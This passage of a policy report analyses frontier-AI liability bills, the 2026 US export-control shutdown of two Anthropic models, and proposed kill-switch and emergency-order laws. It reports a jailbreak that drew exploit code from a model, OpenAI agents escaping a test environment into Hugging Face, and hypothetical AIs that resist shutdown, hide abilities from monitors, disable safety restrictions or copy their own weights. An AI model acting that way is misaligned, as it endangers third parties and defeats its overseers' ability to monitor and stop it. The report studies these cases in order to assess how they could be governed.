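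Causation is less of an obstacle than opponents suggest, at least for models that stay on a company's own servers. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, told Rhode Island lawmakers that an AI system's output depends on its training data, later modifications, the setting and the user, so courts would struggle to trace an injury to a particular development decision. But under strict liability, victims must show that the model caused the injury, and they don't have to identify a mistake in its development. Weil points out that AI accidents should be easier to trace than the effects of carbon emissions. He accepts, however, that some causal chains are too long for liability. For example, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable if a Chinese laboratory learned from its open model and OpenAI responded to the competition by rushing out a dangerous product.

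Open models make the other objections harder to answer. If Tern publishes its weights, its insurer would have to cover what strangers do with the model for years. Ramakrishnan adds that publishing a model with hacking abilities might help defenders more than attackers, while strict liability would be based only on the successful attacks. But only Tern can decide whether to publish the weights, and if it pays nothing for the harm that follows, it has little financial reason to weigh that risk.

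Strict liability would also only partly remove companies' temptation to skip tests that could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan points out that a company could still face punitive damages if it was proven to have known about a danger. He concludes that liability is not enough without regulation before release. He had taken a similar position in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which led Weil to argue that liability should be the centrepiece.

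### Rhode Island and New York

State legislators turned the idea into bills in 2025. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) used SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A developer would have been strictly liable for injuries of any size to people who were not using its model, when the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it.

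The bill excluded conduct that the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated. Senator Victoria Gu, one of the sponsors, said it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms" (What's Up Newp, 2025). An attacker who uses Tern's model to break into a hospital group intends the break-in, so the hospital group would have had no claim under the bill, and neither would a terrorist's victims.

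The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows a less sensible gap. OpenAI both developed and used the agents. On a literal reading, strict liability would not have applied if OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the break-in. Hugging Face would have had to sue for negligence instead, although that foreseeability would have helped to prove its case.

A developer could also escape strict liability by showing that its model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The developer's own care was irrelevant. In practice, Tern would have been responsible for its model much as an employer is responsible for a careless employee.

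The House committee held the bill for further study on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). The Senate version was also held for further study in March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced a very similar bill, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 9 June 2025. That month the legislature passed his RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases, but it did not take up his strict liability bill. The liability bill had no other sponsor and was back in committee the following January, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

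Rhode Island tried again in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) dropped the compute and cost thresholds and let users as well as bystanders sue. A student who fine-tuned a small model could have been liable for its accidents. TechNet reasonably objected that such liability would discourage people from sharing open models. Its claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety was less convincing, because a company that has to pay for every accident saves money by having fewer, unless it is close to bankruptcy.

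The new version would also have helped developers by turning the two defences in the 2025 bill into "absolute" defences, which would have blocked claims under existing law too. Suppose Tern carelessly released a medical model that gave a patient bad advice, but a competent doctor might have made the same mistake. The new version might have blocked a negligence claim against Tern that the patient could bring today. The defences referred to a "covered model", a term that the new bill no longer defined, so it is unclear which developers could have used them.

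The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed the bill. In its letter, the coalition described the bill as covering harm to non-users, but the sponsors had already removed that limit. The committee held the bill for further study on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published two bills for states to copy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is "an abnormally dangerous activity". This clause would settle the argument about common usage and sellers in any state that adopted it. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer.

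| Question | ARCH Act | Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| How serious must the harm be? | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage | No minimum |
| What must the victim prove? | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who may have to pay? | Frontier developers only | Frontier developers, distributors and companies that deploy the model |
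| Is liability joint and several? | Yes | Yes |
| What if the developer publishes the weights? | It is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years | It remains liable after modifications that it should have expected |
| Can the developer make its customers cover its liability? | No | No |

The last row concerns indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to pay another's legal costs and damages. Tern might require the firm that builds a hospital assistant on Tern's model to indemnify Tern, even though the firm cannot inspect the model's training. Both bills would make such a clause unenforceable. SB 1047 would also have cancelled contract terms that shifted liability. Neither that bill nor the Center for AI Policy's draft, which did include strict liability, became law.

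The ARCH Act fits the legal theory well but does little about harm too large for a developer to pay for. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says that strict liability would give developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. That is true when the developer can pay for the harm. If Tern's release had a 1 in 100 chance of causing $20 billion of harm, Tern would bear the full expected cost of $200 million. For the $500 billion disaster, its expected cost would still be $50 million, because the bill contains neither compulsory insurance nor Weil's punitive damages.

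The act's definition of catastrophe is also broad, because the deaths can come from separate accidents over twelve months. If hundreds of millions of people asked Tern's model for medical advice, it might contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing many more. Tern could then be strictly liable for the deaths and receive no credit for the lives saved. This kind of case worries Ramakrishnan, and a rule that counted only deaths from a single event would mostly avoid it.

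The product liability bill deals better with companies that stop testing to avoid creating evidence. A court would consider the quality of a developer's tests when deciding whether the model was defective, so dropping the pathogen test would count against Tern. A developer would also have to keep its test results and other safety records for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

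Neither bill would let a developer argue that its model had acted on its own. California already has a similar rule in AB 316, in force since January 2026. No one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*. But the law doesn't create strict liability, so a developer can still argue that it took reasonable care.

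### Product liability or protection from lawsuits

Product liability has attracted more interest from legislators than the abnormally dangerous activity rule. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* lists bills in Illinois, New York and other states. In Congress, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems, and would override state law only where the two conflict.

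Under product liability, which is often called strict, a claimant still has to show that the product was defective. To decide whether a design is defective, many American courts weigh its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Someone harmed in a disaster caused by a well-designed frontier model could therefore win under the ARCH Act but lose under ordinary product liability.

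Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would give developers a safe harbour when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their models to serve clients, provided that the developers published certain information about how the models worked and did not act recklessly. Because the safe harbour covers only professional use, the act would do little to change liability for a deliberate catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack. But it might block some of the smaller claims on which Weil's punitive damages depend, including a claim like the one in his clinical trial example if doctors were using the system.

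*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a broader exchange. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed much the same exchange.

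Under Ball's plan, Tern's safety would depend on what the certifier required. If it required the $200 million safeguard, the public would be better protected than under strict liability alone. But applying for certification would be voluntary. If all $500 billion of the possible harm came from customer misuse, certification would save Tern about $50 million in expected damages under strict liability and $20 million under negligence. Tern would be unlikely to spend $200 million for that protection unless the certificate also brought in customers or prevented many smaller lawsuits. A certifier that wanted business would therefore be tempted to require less. Stronger liability would make Ball's plan more attractive to companies, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem.

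### What Europe's strict liability leaves out

The European Union considered two liability laws covering AI and adopted one. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have let people sue over damage caused by the fault of an AI developer, provider or user, according to *Who's Liable for AI Harms*. The directive still required fault, and its main purpose was to make fault and causation easier to prove, so its failure does not show that Europe rejected strict liability.

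The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability and expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

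Strict liability for AI has become law in Europe, but as part of a general rule that also covers products such as toasters and cars. It does not meet this report's test because it is not aimed at developers of frontier models.

The directive also leaves out much of the damage that an AI catastrophe could cause. Only individuals can claim compensation for their own losses. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot recover for property used only for professional purposes, or for data used even partly for those purposes. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect a volunteer who publishes a model but probably not a company that does so as part of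 its business.

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer of a frontier model could use this defence to avoid liability for the kind of unforeseen behaviour that Weil wants developers to pay for.

If the attack on the hospital group happened in Europe, the group could not use the directive to recover its $10 million, because it is a company. A patient whose treatment failed during the attack could claim for her injuries if Tern's model was defective, and the attacker's part in causing them would not reduce what Tern owed her. The directive does not cap damages. But it does not require Tern to carry insurance, so after a large enough disaster she would compete with thousands of other victims for Tern's remaining assets.

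## Government power to shut down a model

Liability makes a developer pay after a disaster, but a government may want to stop a dangerous model before one happens. The US government did so in June 2026 without any AI statute. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. About three weeks later, members of the House introduced two bills that would explicitly let officials order a shutdown.

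### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, to use in defending computer systems.

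Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks thought this could make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and later reported that every other model it tested, including some much less capable ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check.

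Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The letter required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

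The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A customer in Ohio might be a Canadian student. If a service had 50 million foreign users and a nationality check caught 999 out of every 1,000, 50,000 unlicensed exports would still get through. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone, which it did within hours.

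### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology, such as source code, as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, other than a permanent resident, counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

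Commerce had fairly often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said it was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

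The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner, including civilians using Fable 5 for everyday tasks. The other provision fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

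A more basic problem is that the export rules may not cover remote use of a model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on remote servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Congress does not seem to have thought that existing law covered remote use either, since the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to it.

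A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend. It would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, but it would have stopped foreign researchers at Anthropic from doing their work, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the fault.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that a model's outputs are informational materials that the government may not restrict. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question.

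### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting the testers' view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

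According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and report security risks, to disclose any malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on releasing current and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving officials earlier access to its most capable models, letting them test the safeguards before a broad release, and setting aside computing power for government research.

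When Anthropic accepted these terms, it was in a poor position to refuse because its two newest models were switched off and it was preparing to go public. Other companies might reasonably have accepted the same terms in a public rule.

### Twenty approved customers

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to initially limit its imminent release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI started a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June.

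OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company had shared the names of participating partners with the government, but Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found no clear criteria for approval. OpenAI objected to making this a long-term default because the process kept the model from people who defend computer systems and other users. CNA reported that Sam Altman had nothing against extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

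Officially, all of this was voluntary. Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which were powerful enough. Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

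That promise limits only what officials may do under that section, and Commerce used a different law against Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers that saw Anthropic lose two products in one evening will probably follow that path voluntarily.

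### A licence without a licensing law

The June letter had the effect of a licence requirement because it forbade a broad class of transactions until the government approved them. Anthropic had to apply or stop. For its customers, the letter was also a forced halt. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that AI licensing had arrived, though in a form nobody had asked for.

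The licensing schemes that senators had discussed since 2023 would at least have applied to every company above some threshold. Suppose a developer called Tern has a model about as good at hacking as Fable 5, and a researcher finds a way round one of its safeguards. The government has published no standard for how serious the fault must be before Tern needs a licence. Tern can't learn much from Anthropic's case either. Anthropic complained that GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses but faced no controls.

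The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that they had not formally reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic had no AI statute to consult and no set appeal procedure that would have required the government to justify the order. Its options were to apply for a licence, sue or negotiate, and it chose to negotiate.

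Without published criteria, people suspected the order came from a grudge. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Kessler said the letter rested on an evaluation of the models' risks. The request to OpenAI two weeks later somewhat supports his account, since it suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But only Anthropic received a binding order, and outsiders cannot compare the two decisions without the evaluations behind them.

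Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the trouble by advertising how dangerous its model was, which is unfair if the warnings were true. A company that expects frank warnings to lead to a ban will give fewer, and the disclosure laws in California and New York depend heavily on what companies choose to say.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process.

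### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The text Lieu posted (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

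Tern plans to release its new model on 1 March, so the model will have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the revenue test means that particular model, the act would not apply to it until the following January at the earliest. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and every year after that.

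A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving a customer to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the model, but CISA could decide not to require them. Unlike California's SB 1047, the bill does not expressly require companies to be able to stop a training run.

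Homeland Security could issue an order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
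- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm. If a coding assistant turned off a safety restriction without permission in order to finish a job faster, that would probably count as a loss of control, even if it caused no harm. The department could hardly shut down a model for that, because its order has to be proportionate to the incident. But Tern would have to report the episode within 15 days. If its customers gave the model 50 million tasks a day and this happened once in a million tasks, Tern would have to file 50 reports a day, and officials could easily miss a serious one.

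After receiving an order, Tern would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would check. Tern would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. Tern could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months.

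A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. Tern's annual revenue of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, so it could not afford to resist for long. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about $164 million a day and could pay the fine out of its sales. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

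Supporters say the bill closes a gap in the law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports the argument of Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had found the Sanders-Casar ban too strong, that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can actually shut them down. He is right about the law, but Anthropic had just withdrawn two models in an evening without a statute requiring it to be able to do so. For models that customers reach through a company's servers, the new part of the bill is the government's power to order a shutdown. The duty to have a working switch matters more for models running inside a company, where no customer is watching and the staff may not know that anything is wrong.

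### The test that got out

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Press reports linked the AI Kill Switch Act to this incident because Lieu and Moran introduced it only days after OpenAI's disclosure. The breach made the bill look urgent, but the sponsors were already drafting it before the attack was disclosed. The posted text is dated 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

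That may help explain why the bill applies so poorly to the breach. It excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that this was a structured test that went wrong. The department has the better argument, because the exclusion presumably exists to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely, and breaking into another company is not safe. But the sponsors could easily settle the point by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer that its developer has no permission to use.

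The coverage tests are also hard to apply to an unreleased model, because they require the company to offer the technology to others and earn money from it. OpenAI clearly passes for its products, but it is uncertain whether that brings its unreleased models under the act. The other model in the incident belonged to OpenAI's GPT line, which might be enough.

Even if the act had covered everything, its reporting deadline would have come too late. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Its report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. New York's disclosure law gives a developer 72 hours to report. A shutdown on the first day might well have stopped the agents, since they presumably still depended on OpenAI's computers, but only if someone had noticed them by then.

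The bill would not have authorised the June order against Fable 5 either. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and the government was worried about what people might do with it. Nobody had reported that the model had escaped control or caused a disaster. The act would leave export law unchanged, so Commerce could keep sending letters like Lutnick's.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

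Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The procedure below comes from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

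| Question | Export-control order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| What must the government find? | No published standard | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Does it reach unreleased models? | The order named two released models | Unclear | Yes, it can restrict development |
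| How can the developer contest it? | No set procedure | Petition to the department, then the appeals court | Fast hearing, then the district and appeals courts |
| Who must prove the case at the first stage? | Nobody | The bill does not specify | The secretary |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | Ordinary export penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act is the better design for preventing a catastrophe, because the government can act before anyone dies. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But officials would have to predict a disaster, which is much harder than establishing that one has happened. Giving the secretary the burden of proof is a sensible protection against a bad prediction. Under a bill that Anthropic has circulated, a federal judge would have to agree before any shutdown, which protects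 the developer more but could delay action in an emergency.

The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June order, though it seems to be a response to it. Lutnick cited military intelligence and emerging technology, and a future secretary could cite the same grounds and say that the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

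The rest of the bill resembles the state disclosure laws, with stronger audits. According to BillTrack50, licensed private bodies would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois's auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

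Neither bill had become law by the start of December. Ten more members had joined Lieu and Moran by early October, according to PolicyRisk (2026), but only one of them, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, was a Republican. Both bills will probably lapse in early January, but their ideas are likely to return. Moran is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write AI bills.

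### Stop buttons and safety brakes

Other proposals give the power to stop an AI system to people closer to its use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that rank emergency patients or help run critical infrastructure. The people overseeing these systems must be able to halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

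Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on Tern's model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and the assistant starts ranking heart attack patients last. Under Article 14, a nurse could stop the assistant and go back to the old method without affecting Tern's other customers. A shutdown at Tern would also stop the assistant, along with every other product built on the model. Stopping only the assistant is clearly the better response to a local fault, but it would not prevent a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station. For that kind of threat, the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model is the closer equivalent of an American emergency order.

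Microsoft proposed something similar to Article 14 in its May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*. Systems that controlled critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids and water supplies, would need "safety brakes", which Microsoft compared with the brakes in lifts and trains. Operators would test the brakes regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, which could apply a second brake if the first one failed, without relying on the faulty system.

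A train is usually safe once stopped, but shutting down an electricity grid is a disaster. The safe option for a grid is to hand control to people or to an older system that can keep the power on, which operators must maintain and practise using. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly mentions backups and earlier versions, but someone would have to pay for them long before any emergency.

### What a switch cannot reach

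A shutdown works well when the developer holds the only copies of a model and knows that something is wrong. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, which is a good reason to build one that cuts the power or the network from outside rather than to have no switch.

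Stolen or escaped copies are harder to deal with. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief or the model itself could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which is sensible because it may be the last warning before a copy leaves. But the developer has 15 days to report it. Once a copy has left, it could keep running in somebody else's hands even if Tern obeyed every order.

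Published weights raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it might not cover a developer that only posted its weights for download. Suppose Tern publishes a model, 5,000 people download it, and three large cloud companies handle 90% of its use. If each of those companies earned enough from the model to be covered, ordering all three to stop running it would prevent most of the use and therefore most accidents. The orders would do very little to stop terrorists, who need only one of the 5,000 copies. As with licensing, the most important decision about a published model is made before its release.

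Critics also argue that shutdown powers will push people towards models that nobody can shut down. The newsletter writer adakonig, in *The Wrong Lever*, points to Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that appeared soon after the June order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, noted that earlier software export controls, such as the 1990s restrictions on strong encryption, had generally failed. The comparison is reasonable for weights that are already public, but weaker for a model that needs a large data centre and has never left its developer's servers.

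An American developer is unlikely to publish its best model to escape a shutdown law, because it would be giving away the product that earns its revenue. Its customers are more likely to turn to open models. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected in June that the order was hampering their defensive work. A bank that lost Fable 5 overnight, without knowing when it would return, might sensibly keep an open model on its own computers as a backup. If enough customers did the same, a future order would be less disruptive but would also stop a smaller share of the world's AI.

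## Why disclosure passed and the stronger proposals did not

The best single explanation of why disclosure passed is that it placed very little burden on the leading companies. This doesn't account for every case below, but some rival explanations account for fewer.

| Idea | Furthest its text got | Who stopped it | What came instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on large training runs | Sanders-Casar bill in Congress, September 2026 | Nobody formally; it is in committee and Trump opposes it | Short, partial pauses that companies chose |
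| Federal licensing | The charter in the same bill | Blumenthal and Hawley never filed a licensing bill; OpenAI and Microsoft turned against the idea | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Permits, strict liability and emergency powers in one act | Center for AI Policy's published drafts, 2024 and 2025 | No member of Congress sponsored it | Nothing |
| Shutdown capability and a duty of reasonable care | Passed by California's legislature, 2024 | Governor Newsom | Published safety plans |
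| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Signed in New York, December 2025 | Governor Hochul, by amendment | Published safety plans and registration |
| Strict liability alone | Bills in Rhode Island and New York | State committees | Ordinary negligence law |
| Emergency orders | Two House bills, 2026 | Nobody formally; both are in committee | Export controls on two models, for 18 days |
| Annual outside audits | Signed in Illinois, July 2026 | California lawmakers, who cut them from SB 53 | In California, a duty to say whether outsiders tested the model |
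| Disclosure | In force in California; signed in New York and Illinois | Nobody | |

Legislators in California and New York passed strong text, and each state's Democratic governor got rid of it. Congress hasn't held a vote in either chamber on any of the stronger bills, but it hasn't passed a disclosure law for frontier developers either. Disclosure therefore did better than licensing partly because campaigners took it to state legislatures, which pass a lot of bills, and took licensing to Congress, which passes few.

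### What the rules cost the companies

If cost decided the outcome, the bills that passed should have been the ones that copied existing industry practice. CSIS found roughly this pattern in the states. It also cites a 2025 University of Oxford study, which found that several companies' published safety frameworks already had a great deal in common with the EU's code of practice.

Disclosure costs a developer much less than a licensing delay would. Suppose Tern, the imagined developer, expects its new model to bring in $1 billion a year. If five employees who each cost $400,000 a year write and update its framework, disclosure costs Tern $2 million a year. A licensing review that delayed the release by two months would cost it about $167 million in sales.

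Companies do resist disclosure when they would have to reveal information they want to keep secret, which supports this explanation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows a California bill that required developers to disclose what data they had trained their models on. Opponents objected that the bill was hard to carry out, defined its terms vaguely and did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let developers give the amount of data as a broad range, and exempted some systems, such as those that operate aircraft.

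Expense to companies does not fully explain which proposals passed, and there are two exceptions. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June 2026, so a duty to keep a shutdown capability should cost a company like that almost nothing. Yet the newer state bills all left it out, and CSIS calls it one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Perhaps it stayed unpopular despite later amendments because the February 2024 version of the bill seemed to cover copies on other people's computers. Illinois is the other exception, because it requires annual audits, a real expense that companies were not already obliged to pay.

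Lawmakers and companies also influenced each other. The companies wrote some of their frameworks because governments asked for them at the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published a model transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators. CSIS describes the two sides as evolving together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in each negotiation. Because companies helped write the rules, they were unlikely to find them very expensive to follow.

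### Judging whether a model is safe

There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, and this was the best objection to licensing in 2023. If it were also the main reason the stronger proposals failed, we would expect rules that require someone to judge a model's safety to have failed and the rest to have passed.

The difficulty of judging whether a model is safe may help explain why Illinois's audit requirement passed and New York's ban was abandoned. Illinois's auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework, which they can do without knowing what a safe model looks like. New York's ban would have required a judge to decide whether a release created an "unreasonable risk".

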